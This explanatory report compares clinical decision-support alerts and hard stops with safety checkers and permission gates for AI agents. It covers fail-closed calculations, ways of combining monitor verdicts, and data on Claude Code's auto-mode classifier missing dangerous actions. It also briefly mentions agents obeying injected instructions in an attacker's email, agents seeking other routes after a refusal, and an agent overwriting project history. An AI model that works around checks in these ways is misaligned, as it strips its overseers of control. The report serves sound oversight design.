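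ONC can permit a newer version of a standard without writing a new rule. Under its Standards Version Advancement Process (SVAP), ONC takes public comments and publishes a yearly list of approved versions, which developers of certified software may choose to use. ONC's *Standards Version Advancement Process Approved Standards for 2026* (2026) includes CRD 2.2.1, which developers could use from 29 August, 60 days after the list came out. Version 2.0.1 remains valid, so an insurer may have to support EHRs certified to either version.

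The number of permitted versions is likely to grow. ONC used to treat each year's approvals as temporary, but its *Advancements in Health IT* (2026) announced that approved versions would now normally remain available. For US Core, a developer certified to version 6.1.0 may also support 7.0.0, 8.0.0 and 9.0.0. This gives EHR vendors more time to upgrade, but anyone building a checker for all of them has more versions to test.

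CDS Hooks is not on the 2026 list, so 2.0.1 remains the only version that counts for certification. In ONC's *§170.315(j)(20) Workflow triggers for decision support interventions* (2025), the criterion requires "at least one of the implementation specifications" in a list that has one entry so far, so ONC could add another. The same guidance marked the criterion as not open to SVAP updates, although ONC's overview of the rule described it as eligible for future ones. If HL7 publishes version 3.0.0 soon, vendors will probably have to wait at least until the 2027 list to certify to it.

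### What agent protocols can borrow

The Model Context Protocol names its versions by date and assigns a new date only when the protocol changes incompatibly. Applications state which version they use, so a server can detect a mismatch. A CDS Hooks checker cannot do this from the standard fields. However, the protocol changes quickly. The March 2025 version let applications send several requests in one batch, and the June 2025 version removed that feature.

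Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is a beta with a version number below 1.0, which by convention means that any part of it may change at any time. That is reasonable for a new design, but a company that writes fifty policies for it should expect to revise some of them.

Several of HL7's rules would transfer easily. The specification's eight interception points could be versioned separately, so that Microsoft could change what a policy receives before a tool call without affecting the check on the final output. A published point should keep its meaning, and a rating of 5 should require production use by independent companies. Agent developers could also improve on HL7's record by deciding, before they publish the first hook, how to retire one.

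Ignoring unknown fields is riskier for agents. If a company's policy set a limit using the running totals in draft version 1.1 of Uchibeke's passport, an older checker that ignored those totals would not enforce the limit. A checker should therefore reject any policy it cannot fully interpret, even if it ignores extra background information in a request.

New verdicts cause a similar problem on the host's side. If a checker starts returning "escalate" to a host that supports only "allow" and "deny", the host must not treat it as permission. In CDS Hooks, an EHR that ignores a new optional part of a card can still show the clinician the rest. An agent's host cannot safely ignore a verdict in this way, so adding one should count as a major change, or the standard should require hosts to hold any action whose verdict they do not recognise.

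Version numbers also depend on somebody noticing that a change is incompatible, as the order-sign example shows. Test fixtures (stored inputs paired with the expected verdicts) can catch some of these mistakes automatically. Microsoft's demonstration compared verdicts between Python and Node programs. Comparing verdicts between releases in the same way would show whether a "deny" had become an "allow", at least for the situations the fixtures cover.

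Fixtures would have to cover the tools too, since a tool's maker can change it without any change to the protocol. If an update renames an email tool's "to" field, a policy that blocks certain addresses may have no address to check. The safe response to a missing recipient is to hold the email, but that will sometimes stop legitimate work after an update, and will do so more often if tools change frequently.

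Regulators would struggle to keep up with this pace. The Model Context Protocol did not exist when HL7 published CRD 2.0.1 in January 2024, and it had three versions by the time the US rule requiring that guide took effect. A law that named one version of an agent protocol would need something like SVAP from the start, probably with updates more than once a year.

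## Should a checker advise or block, and what if it does not answer?

A checker should block an action when a wrong action would do much more harm than a delay, and merely advise when the delay could be more dangerous. If the checker does not answer, the host faces a similar choice between stopping and proceeding, but it may decide differently because silence, unlike a refusal, is usually not evidence against the action. A host with several checkers also needs a rule for combining their answers.

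Whether a checker can block an action is independent of what happens if it doesn't answer. Claude Code blocks an action when a hook returns "deny", but by default it proceeds if the hook crashes. A hospital could do the reverse by letting clinicians dismiss any warning but preventing them from signing an order until the checker has answered.

### The warfarin trial

Strom and colleagues (2010) tested blocking in a randomised trial at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals, using the drug pair from the earlier example, warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Pharmacists there already telephoned clinicians who ordered both drugs. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, reports that the ethics board at first rejected the trial because blocking seemed so obviously better that the board thought it unethical to leave a control group with phone calls. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*,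 the board later required monitoring so that the trial could end early if patients were getting hurt.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, most of them junior doctors, to blocking or to the usual phone calls. In the blocking group, a pop-up told clinicians that the system could not process the order. They could get past it by entering that the order was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia. Otherwise they had to call the pharmacist. Strom called this a "nearly hard stop" because the workaround was deliberately inconvenient.

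The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the blocking group and 20 of 148 (14%) in the control group. The comparison may overstate the block's advantage, because a pharmacist's phone call could easily come more than ten minutes after the order.

The ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the blocking group had gone without a drug they needed, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. IBTimes' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days, though Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) describes the warfarin cases as inadvertent discontinuation, so the block had interrupted a treatment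 nobody meant to stop.

Four delays in 194 blocks is about 2%. Whether the blocks were worth those delays depends on how many serious bleeds they prevented, and a count of reordered drugs doesn't measure that. The list of accepted reasons was also very short. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals receive both drugs, some of them for good reason, and a clinician who needed the antibiotic to treat an infection rather than prevent one had to rely on the phone.

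### Later evidence on hard stops

Powers and colleagues at Yale (2018) reviewed 32 studies of hard stops, including blocks that a third party can lift. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, hard stops improved the process of care in roughly 80% to 90% of the studies that measured it, and improved outcomes in a similar share of the studies that measured those. Four studies compared hard stops with soft stops, which let the user proceed after giving a reason. Three favoured the hard stop, and the fourth, about renewing orders for physical restraints, found no difference. No study compared how often the two types caused harm, so the review cannot show whether the delays in Philadelphia were unusual.

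Some users found ways around the blocks. In one study, staff avoided a template for chemotherapy notes because it contained hard stops. In another, the researchers suspected users of entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. Entering a false value can be worse than ignoring a warning, because other checkers and clinicians rely on the same record.

Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts of all kinds. Prescribing improved in 58 of them, including all four that used only passive alerts, which need no response. Randomised trials, which give stronger evidence, found a benefit less often than the other studies did (8 of 13, compared with 50 of 56). Only about ten studies measured what happened to patients.

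The most useful recent evidence concerns a laboratory test for *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that causes diarrhoea. The test also detects the bacterium in people who carry it harmlessly, so a patient whose diarrhoea comes from laxatives can get a misleading positive. *Head-to-Head Comparison of "Soft Stop" and "Hard Stop" alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that at a 652-bed hospital, 35 of 89 patients with positive tests had taken laxatives in the previous 48 hours. The hospital first introduced a warning, and for six months a doctor contacted everyone who ignored it, but the hospital's reported infection ratio did not change. The ratio fell after the hospital blocked tests for patients who had recently taken laxatives.

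That result is less impressive than it sounds, because hospitals must report positive tests and can pay penalties for high rates, and fewer tests can lower the reported ratio without preventing any infections. It matters more whether the block left infected patients untreated. In *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing*, Doughman, Weber and colleagues (2023) followed 20 patients whose tests a specialist had refused at a North Carolina hospital. None later received antibiotics for the infection, and the only one who needed testing again tested negative. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* also reports no harm from delayed tests after a similar block. The numbers are small, but they suggest that blocking a test is safer than blocking a drug.

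### The arguments for advice and for blocking

The main argument for advice is that the checker does not have all the relevant facts. The North Carolina hospital blocked orders that broke its testing guideline, but specialists could approve exceptions. They reviewed 53 orders and approved 33. Clinicians bypassed the specialists for another 32. Two of these clinicians later explained that their patients had refused the laxatives, but nobody had recorded the refusals, so the checker could not take them into account.

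Supporters of blocking can reply that this is an argument for a good exception process. The specialists let through the tests they considered justified, and the share of orders that bypassed them fell from 53% in the first month to 33% in the sixth. But an exception process needs staff. At UMass Memorial Medical Center, a similar block required approval from an infection specialist, and Rader, Philip and colleagues (2026) report that it operated only from 7am to 5pm on weekdays, or 50 of the 168 hours in a week. Outside those hours, when approvers were presumably harder to reach, clinicians could order the test without approval.

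The main argument for blocking is that people can ignore advice, and clinicians dismiss most warnings. The North Carolina hospital had tried a warning first, and it had no effect. Blocking matters most when nobody can undo the action, as with a payment when the recipient has already moved the money elsewhere.

The opposing argument is that a block is not the only protection. A pharmacist may still catch a bad prescription after the clinician signs it. Developers can also split an irreversible action into stages. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, analyse an agent that releases new software. If an incident freezes all releases after a rollout has started, a check at the start comes too early to account for it. They show that a safe design needs a later step that the checker can still refuse, such as the second phase of a two-phase rollout.

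The argument for advice is much weaker for agents that run without supervision. A clinician can disregard a warning because she has met the patient, but an agent may disregard one because of a sentence in an attacker's email. In the AIRGuard tests, a policy stated only in the prompt stopped far fewer attacks than one the host enforced. Wrong blocks remain a problem, but escalating to a person is usually a better remedy than letting the agent overrule the checker.

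### What an agent does after a refusal

When a gate refuses an action, the agent receives an error message and may try again. Gu and Zhu point out that each retry requires another call to the model. They prove that the safe gate that refuses as little as possible at each step can cause far more refusals overall than a stricter one.

In their example, a release agent must run tests and a security scan, in either order, before it deploys. Suppose it tends to request deployment as soon as the tests finish. A permissive gate lets it run the tests first, then has to refuse deployment until the scan is done. A stricter gate makes it run the scan first, so it is ready to deploy when the tests finish. The stricter order is better if the probability that the agent makes the premature request is above 43/60, or about 72%. This is a mathematical result, and real agents may not behave so predictably.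 If the estimate of that probability is wrong, the gate remains safe, and the only harm is extra retries.

### When the checker is silent

CDS Hooks lets the EHR decide what to do when a checker fails. In *May 2018 Ballot Comment 12*, bvdh (2018), a reviewer from Philips Healthcare, asked what happens when there is an error. The proposed response was to document the possible error codes but not how the EHR should behave. A participant in *How should a cds-service let an EHR know* had already argued that the EHR should decide how to handle even planned downtime, since the checker's maker would warn its customers in advance.

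The insurers' guide has a clearer rule because a reviewer challenged an early draft. HL7's draft accepted that a user might be "blocked" until the insurer's service replied, and required a reply within 5 seconds in 95% of cases. The reviewer asked HL7 what would happen to the clinician in the other 5%, and objected to tying up systems that are essential for timely care. The guide now requires the EHR to give the clinician a way to continue.

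Microsoft's Agent Control Specification and Uchibeke's passport fail closed instead. Gu and Zhu's gate goes further by stopping all actions and calling a person if it observes an event that does not fit its model of the workflow, because its record of what has happened may no longer be correct.

Failing closed can stop a lot of work. Suppose a checker fails to answer 1% of calls, at random, and a task needs 200 tool calls. The chance that the task finishes without a stall is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. With a failure rate of 0.1%, it is 82%, and with 0.01%, it is 98%. Automatic retries would clear many brief failures, but not a long outage. When the checker is unavailable, the host should tell the agent so, because an agent that thinks its action was refused may look for another way to do the same thing.

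### When is failing closed better?

The answer depends on four quantities:

- p, the share of pending actions that are harmful
- c, the share of harmful actions that the checker would catch
- H, the harm if a harmful action goes through
- D, the cost of delaying a legitimate action

Suppose a host that fails closed holds the action until the checker recovers. The harmful actions that the checker would have missed go through under either policy, so they cancel out. The expected loss for each unanswered call is then:

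Fail open: p × c × H

Fail closed: (1 − p) × D

Failing closed is better when D is less than p × c × H / (1 − p).

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a month and its checker fails to answer 1% of the time, leaving 100 payments unchecked. Assume that 0.5% of payments are harmful, at a cost of $2,000 each, that the checker would catch 80% of those, and that delaying a legitimate payment costs $5 in staff time. Failing open, which lets the unchecked payments through, costs 100 × 0.005 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $800 a month. Failing closed, which holds them, costs 100 × 0.995 × $5 = $497.50, so it is cheaper. If each delay cost more than about $8, failing open would be cheaper.

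The outage rate does not affect which policy is better, as long as the other numbers stay the same, because a checker that failed ten times as often would make both losses ten times as large. A rising outage rate is therefore a reason to repair the checker, but not a reason to start letting actions proceed when it does not answer.

Other actions give different answers. The figures below are also invented, with the checker again catching 80% of harmful actions:

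| Pending action | Harmful share | Harm if it passes | Cost of a delay | Break-even delay cost | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a supplier | 0.5% | $2,000 | $5 | $8 | Fail closed |
| Delete a customer database | 1% | $500,000 | $200 | $4,040 | Fail closed |
| Restart a crashed online shop | 1% | $5,000 | $500 | $40 | Fail open |
| Read a public web page | 0.1% | $50 | $0.10 | $0.04 | Fail open |

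The restart resembles an urgent prescription, since the action carries some risk but waiting does serious harm. A single default would therefore be wrong for some tools.

The calculation is different when the checker refuses a restart. Suppose it also refuses 1% of legitimate restarts. Out of 10,000 restarts, it would refuse 80 harmful ones and 99 legitimate ones. Obeying these refusals would prevent $400,000 of harm and delay 99 legitimate restarts, which is worthwhile if each delay costs less than about $4,040. At $500 per delay, the host should obey the checker's refusals but not wait for it when it does not answer.

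The formula assumes outages are unrelated to attacks. If an attacker can crash the checker, perhaps with a very large input, unanswered calls will be more dangerous than ordinary ones. If 20% of unanswered restarts were harmful, the break-even delay cost would rise from $40 to $1,000, and failing closed would become the better policy. But an attacker could then halt the shop's recovery by keeping the checker offline.

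Delays can also do more harm as they add up. Holding a hundred payments for a minute each may have almost no effect, but holding them over a weekend could leave suppliers unpaid.

Escalating to a person can cost less than either policy. If somebody promptly reviewed the 100 unanswered payments for $3 each and caught 80% of the harmful ones, as the checker does, the cost would be $300. If the reviewer caught only half, the extra losses would raise the total to $600, more than holding the payments would cost.

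### Combining several verdicts

Checkers may word their answers differently, so a host first has to translate them. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes AgenticRV, a system in which the host converts each answer into "permit", "reject", "inconclusive" or "error" and then applies a policy. Under "deny-overrides", one rejection blocks the action. A unanimity rule requires every checker to permit it, and a priority rule gives the decision to the highest-ranked checker.

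Ferrando tested deny-overrides with a scripted agent that responds to computer incidents. One checker requires a recent approval and a recent backup before the agent applies a fix, and blocks reports that the application has labelled as secret. The other searches the report itself for a secret key or a forbidden destination. The scripts contained 34 tool calls, 6 of them unsafe. All six unsafe calls ran with no checker, two ran with either checker alone, and none ran with both. All 28 safe calls still went through with both checkers in place. Ferrando designed the cases so that each checker would be necessary, so the result shows that the combination works but not how often it would help in practice.

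In another test, the agent obtained approval for one incident and then tried to send a report about a different one. The approval checker rejected the report, the content checker permitted it, and the host correctly blocked it. When Ferrando removed the incident's identifier from the data, the unsafe report went through. When he instead hid the approvals, the host blocked both legitimate reports. In both cases the checkers lacked information they needed, and no rule for combining their verdicts can make up for that.

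Under deny-overrides, the checkers' mistakes also add up. If five checkers each wrongly reject 2% of legitimate actions, and their mistakes are independent, the host will block almost 10% of them. If each fails to answer 1% of the time and the host fails closed for all of them, it will hold nearly 5% of calls. A host can hold fewer calls by making only some checkers mandatory and proceeding when the others do not answer.

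In medicine, deny-overrides could leave a patient with no treatment. Suppose one service rejects trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole because the patient takes warfarin, and another rejects nitrofurantoin because the patient's kidney function is too poor. Both objections are reasonable, so somebody has to decide which risk to accept or find a third drug. Escalating to a clinician is safer than using a priority rule, which could settle the conflict automatically only if its author had anticipated it and ranked the services correctly for it.

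The host must also decide how long a rejection lasts. Some checkers record a violation permanently. If an agent tries once to apply a fix without approval, these checkers reject every later request, even after the agent gets approval. Ferrando considers this reasonable when the aim is to abandon the task. Otherwise, he recommends judging each request on the relevant history and keeping the failed attempt in the audit log. Resetting the checker after each rejection would be dangerous because it could also erase the record that somebody had withdrawn an approval.

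## What happens when there are too many warnings to read?

People dismiss most warnings, often rightly, but they also dismiss some that could have prevented harm. When people stop paying attention after a long run of warnings that didn't matter, it is usually called alert fatigue. Clinicians have had this problem for more than twenty years, and people who approve AI agents' actions now have it too.

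### How often clinicians override warnings

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of drug interaction warnings and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90%, even after adjustments had greatly reduced the number of warnings. The studies differ so much that neither average is a good estimate for any one hospital.

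Clinicians also override most warnings of other kinds. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians at a 793-bed hospital overrode 73.3% of warnings about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. In an outpatient study also led by Nanji, clinicians received 157,483 warnings on about two million orders and overrode 53% of them, according to HealthExec's *Study*. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that two Saudi hospitals produced 4,446,730 warnings on 5,114,310 orders, and that clinicians overrode 95% of them. That is about eleven times as many warnings per order as in the outpatient study. In the Saudi hospitals, each drug ordered for an inpatient set off more than three warnings on average. The number of warnings may explain part of the higher override rate, though the warnings probably also differed in quality.

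The most recent large count comes from an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai, where software flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024, about 5% of the total (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*). Doctors still issued 67% of the flagged prescriptions, some after a revision.

Clinicians spend little time on each warning. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where 53,106 pop-ups a month took up roughly 71 hours of staff time, or just under five seconds each. That is enough time to close a pop-up but hardly enough to look up a laboratory result.

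The override rate also depends on how a hospital counts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 warnings from an emergency department in Seoul, mostly about doses. The computer logs listed 182 of them as heeded. When the researchers read the patients' records, they found that in at least 155 of those cases the doctor had removed the order but prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. A CDS Hooks service that relied on feedback about its cards could also overcount heeded warnings, because the feedback does not cover what the clinician orders later.

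### When an override is the right decision

Only 28 of the 382 warnings in Seoul, or 7.3%, were relevant to the patient. The reviewers judged that doctors had responded appropriately to 92.4% of all warnings, mostly by overriding irrelevant ones. But the doctors also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant warnings, more than half.

The Seoul figures probably make the system look worse than it was, because Park and colleagues chose warnings that doctors often overrode. The reviewers also agreed only moderately on which warnings were relevant, and less on whether the doctor had responded well.

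Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of overrides judged appropriate varied widely by type of warning. Depending on the study, reviewers considered 63% to 100% of allergy overrides appropriate, and 0% to 95% of drug interaction overrides. Each study used its own criteria, so part of that spread comes from reviewers disagreeing about what counts as a good reason.

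Warnings about kidney function stand out because clinicians often override them wrongly. At Nanji's 793-bed hospital, about 60% of all overrides were appropriate, but only 2.2% of overrides of kidney warnings were, according to Becker's Hospital Review. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that 29.4% of such overrides were appropriate. The 40 prescribers who each saw more than 20 kidney warnings overrode 90.5% of them, while the rest averaged 70%. This fits the idea of fatigue, but these prescribers may also see the same patients repeatedly and already know about their kidneys.

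Inappropriate overrides seem to be more dangerous than appropriate ones. In one intensive care study that Poly and colleagues reviewed, there were 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. This comparison cannot show how many of the events clinicians would have prevented by obeying the warnings. Few studies look at what happened to patients. O'Sullivan and colleagues found only five among the 44 they reviewed.

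### Whether decision support improves care anyway

Computerised decision support improves care by a small amount on average. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials covering 1.2 million patients. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. In a typical control group, 39% of patients received that care, so with decision support about 45% would, and more than half would still go without. For prescribing alone, the gain was 4.4 points.

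The effect on patients' health was smaller still. Thirty trials reported results such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure or had a blood clot in the lung, and the median improvement was 0.3 points. Even a reminder that is always followed can barely change a patient's health if the recommended step is only weakly linked to the outcome.

A quarter of the trials achieved gains of at least 10 points, and one reached 62, but Kwan and colleagues could not explain why these trials did so well. Systems did 4.8 points better than others if they made clinicians give a reason for declining the advice, and 4.4 points better if they let clinicians carry out the advice on the spot, as a suggestion in CDS Hooks does. These comparisons are between different trials, so something else about the better systems may be responsible. Only 17 of the 122 trials took alert fatigue into account in designing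 or delivering the system, and their advantage of 1.7 points could easily be due to chance.

A newer synthesis, *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022), suggests that many clinicians never use the advice. Average uptake was 34.2%, according to Healthcare Economist, and only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies had reported uptake. Uptake was higher where developers had first checked that the patient data behind the advice existed and were of good quality.

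### What reduces the burden

The best evidence is for showing only the serious warnings. In 2018 and 2019, nine Dutch intensive care units switched, in random order, to a system that warned only about drug combinations that pose a high risk in intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, the use of those combinations fell by 12% after adjustment for differences between the units and their patients. Only five of the units had drug interaction warnings beforehand, so the result combines the effect of reducing warnings in those five with the effect of introducing them in the other four.

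The Shanghai hospital sorts its alerts into three levels. A doctor can ignore a reminder, must revise the prescription or give a reason after a warning, and must revise the prescription after a mandatory alert. The system stopped 0.99% of flagged prescriptions at the reminder level, 54.2% at the warning level and 96.9% at the mandatory level. Much of this difference reflects what each level permits. The reminders are still hard to justify, because they made up 42% of everything the system flagged but stopped only 517 of 52,146 prescriptions.

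Adding warnings can sometimes help, though. In April 2024 the hospital's pharmacists corrected the dose rule for a steroid nasal spray in children aged 3 to 11. The software had been flagging two to four such prescriptions a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. Over the year, 85% of the flagged spray prescriptions were stopped before they reached the pharmacy. The share of all flagged prescriptions that the system stopped rose from 22% in March to 40% in May, then fell to 33% by December. Doctors were evidently willing to act on thousands more warnings when the mistake was clear and easy to fix.

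Another remedy is to use more of the patient's record. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most of one system's warnings were correct in content, but many were irrelevant to the patient. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* builds on the idea that an allergy warning is usually pointless if the patient has since taken the drug without trouble. In CDS Hooks, however, requesting the extra data can slow the checker's reply.

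Some warnings can be removed entirely. In *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025), the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) recommends limiting interaction warnings to severe risks and dropping duplicate warnings for drugs that patients take only as needed. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a hospital that asked its doctors about 35 types of warning. They found the most problematic to be a notice that pharmacists would not check prescriptions after a certain hour, followed by a notice that the hospital would be paid less for a prescription with too many drugs on it. Neither is about a danger in the prescription itself. The hospital removed two of the 35 types, including one that only stated that a drug was powerful.

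### Why most warnings about rare harms are wrong

Even a fairly accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. As in the earlier calculation about failing closed, p is the share of actions that are harmful, and c is the share of harmful actions that the checker catches. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless actions that it flags.

Share of warnings that are correct = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

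Suppose clinicians enter 10,000 orders, of which 0.5% are harmful. The checker catches 80% of the harmful orders and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It therefore gives 40 correct warnings and about 498 false ones. That makes 7.4% of the warnings correct, so a clinician would have to read about 13 to find a real one. These inputs are invented, but the 7.4% is close to what Park and colleagues found in Seoul.

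Catching every harmful order would raise the share of correct warnings to only 9.1%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 13.9%. A developer who wants people to keep reading the warnings should therefore reduce false alarms first, though this usually means missing some harmful orders.

A high override rate can be compatible with good judgement. If 7.4% of warnings are correct, a clinician with perfect judgement would override the other 92.6%.

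### People approving agents' actions

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic suspects that many users click without reading, but the approval rate cannot establish this, because most of the commands are harmless and a careful user would approve those too. The rejection rate for plans is more telling. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting work, so they evidently do read when there are few decisions and each one shapes the result.

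Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is better evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 professional testers, who were told they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

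The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own code, because they were working in a test environment where a destroyed file would not have harmed them. The decline over a session is harder to explain this way, since the stakes were just as low at the start. But even fresh testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands, so reducing the number of requests would probably not be enough to make people good at catching them.

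Many users have stopped answering permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule to approve some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. For example, a rule that allows every Python script also allows one that deletes the user's files.

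Anthropic found that experienced users approve more actions automatically, but also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic suggests that these users watch the work and step in when necessary. That may be true, but an interruption can come after the damage is done. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections, and none of the five most common reasons was clearly about safety.

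All these figures come from one company, and the permission data are from a tool for programmers. Office workers who approve emails or payments may behave differently, in either direction.

### Checkers that do not tire

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission requests with a check by a second AI model. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. Reading files and editing the user's own project need no check. Riskier calls, such as shell commands, go to a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking. If the filter flags a call, the model checks it again, reasoning step by step.

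Anthropic gave this checker the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and it blocked 89% of them regardless of session length. The testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked. It allowed 116 commands, of which the testers had refused only 6, so 110 got past both. A tester who reviewed everything the checker had allowed would therefore have caught about one in twenty of its mistakes.

This comparison leaves out false alarms, so a checker that refused every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic measured false alarms separately, on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff. The fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Adding the second look cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

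With these rates and an assumed share of harmful calls, the formula gives the share of blocks that are correct:

| Harmful share of calls | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 68% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 200 checked calls in one task has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming they occur at random. Anthropic limits the disruption by letting the agent continue after a refusal, with an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code hands the decision to the user. When it runs without a user, the process stops instead, so three false alarms in a row could end an overnight job.

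In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent would overwrite the project's history. A checker that mistakes this request for consent to the overwrite will probably do so for every user who phrases it that way.

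More context helps here, as it does in medicine. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the checker with made-up cases. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the checker more information about the user's environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of attacks the checker missed fell from 12% to 7%.

People can still review agents' actions if the checker selects which ones they see. Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day and 0.1% of them are harmful. At Anthropic's error rates, the checker would flag about 4,800 calls, of which 830 would be harmful. Reviewing all the flagged calls at a minute each would take 80 hours, or a working day for ten people. About one flagged call in six would be harmful, compared with one in a thousand if people reviewed everything. It is unclear whether reviewers would pay attention. Anthropic's testers saw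 an ordinary permission request with nothing to mark it as suspicious, and people may respond differently to a call that a checker has flagged and explained.

Somebody also has to be available to respond in time. When a doctor in Shanghai gives a reason for ignoring a warning and a pharmacist is online, the software sends the prescription to the pharmacist, who has 30 seconds to object before it goes through. Pharmacists ran out of time on 295 of the 1,384 prescriptions that reached them.

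## How do users know that an installed checker works?

Users can only reliably find out by sending the checker dangerous test actions on the system where it is installed and seeing whether it catches them. Almost 3,000 US hospitals tested their systems this way in 2024, using made-up patients, and recent scores suggest that the systems miss about a quarter of dangerous orders. Most tests of AI agents' checkers have taken place in laboratories.

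A test can establish three different things, shown here for the warfarin service described earlier:

| Kind of test | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Do the messages follow the standard? | The card has a summary, a source and a valid urgency level |
| Accuracy | Does the checker judge correctly? | Given the antibiotic order and a medication list with warfarin, it returns a warning |
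| Performance in place | Does the installed whole catch bad actions? | A doctor at this hospital who orders the antibiotic for a patient on warfarin sees the warning |

A service with flawless messages and sound judgement can still fail in place. In athenahealth's EHR, for example, the warfarin service would never run.

### Warnings that silently stopped

Patients who take amiodarone, a heart drug, need a yearly thyroid test, and the record system at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston was supposed to remind clinicians to order it. In February 2013 a researcher tried to demonstrate this reminder, but it did not appear for several test patients. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced the fault to November 2009, when the system's internal code for amiodarone was changed from 40 to 7099 but the reminder rule was not updated.

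The fault was hard to see because the number of reminders held steady for the first year and then fell gradually. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, and new patients did not qualify for the reminder until they had taken the drug for a year. The researchers estimate that 9,774 of an expected 33,293 reminders never appeared.

The researchers then plotted the daily count for all 201 active reminders and found a second silent failure. The system had stopped reminding clinicians to order lead tests for two-year-olds, although Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children. Somebody had added conditions about sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by accident, and left their values blank, so no child could meet them. The reminder was off for 850 days, and about 177,000 reminders were not issued. The number of children affected is much lower, because one visit can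 set off the same reminder several times. The staff's change log had no entry for the edit and the automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore backup tapes to find out what had happened.

Two other faults produced too many warnings, and users complained almost immediately. In one case, after a software upgrade, the system recommended mammograms and Pap smears for a two-month-old boy. The hospital fixed the fault within days, but by then the system had given about 860,000 extra warnings. In the other case, a separate drug classification service restarted with a database fault and began reporting that no drug belonged to the antiplatelet class, which includes aspirin. For 19 days, clinicians got reminders to prescribe such drugs to heart patients who already took them. The service responded throughout, so even a host that failed closed would not have detected the fault.

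Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Eighteen had seen EHR upgrades contribute to a malfunction, and 18 had seen changes to codes or data fields contribute to one. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, but only 9 had learned of them from ongoing testing. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. People with a malfunction to report were probably more likely to answer, but the respondents may have undercounted silent failures because users rarely report a warning that fails to appear.

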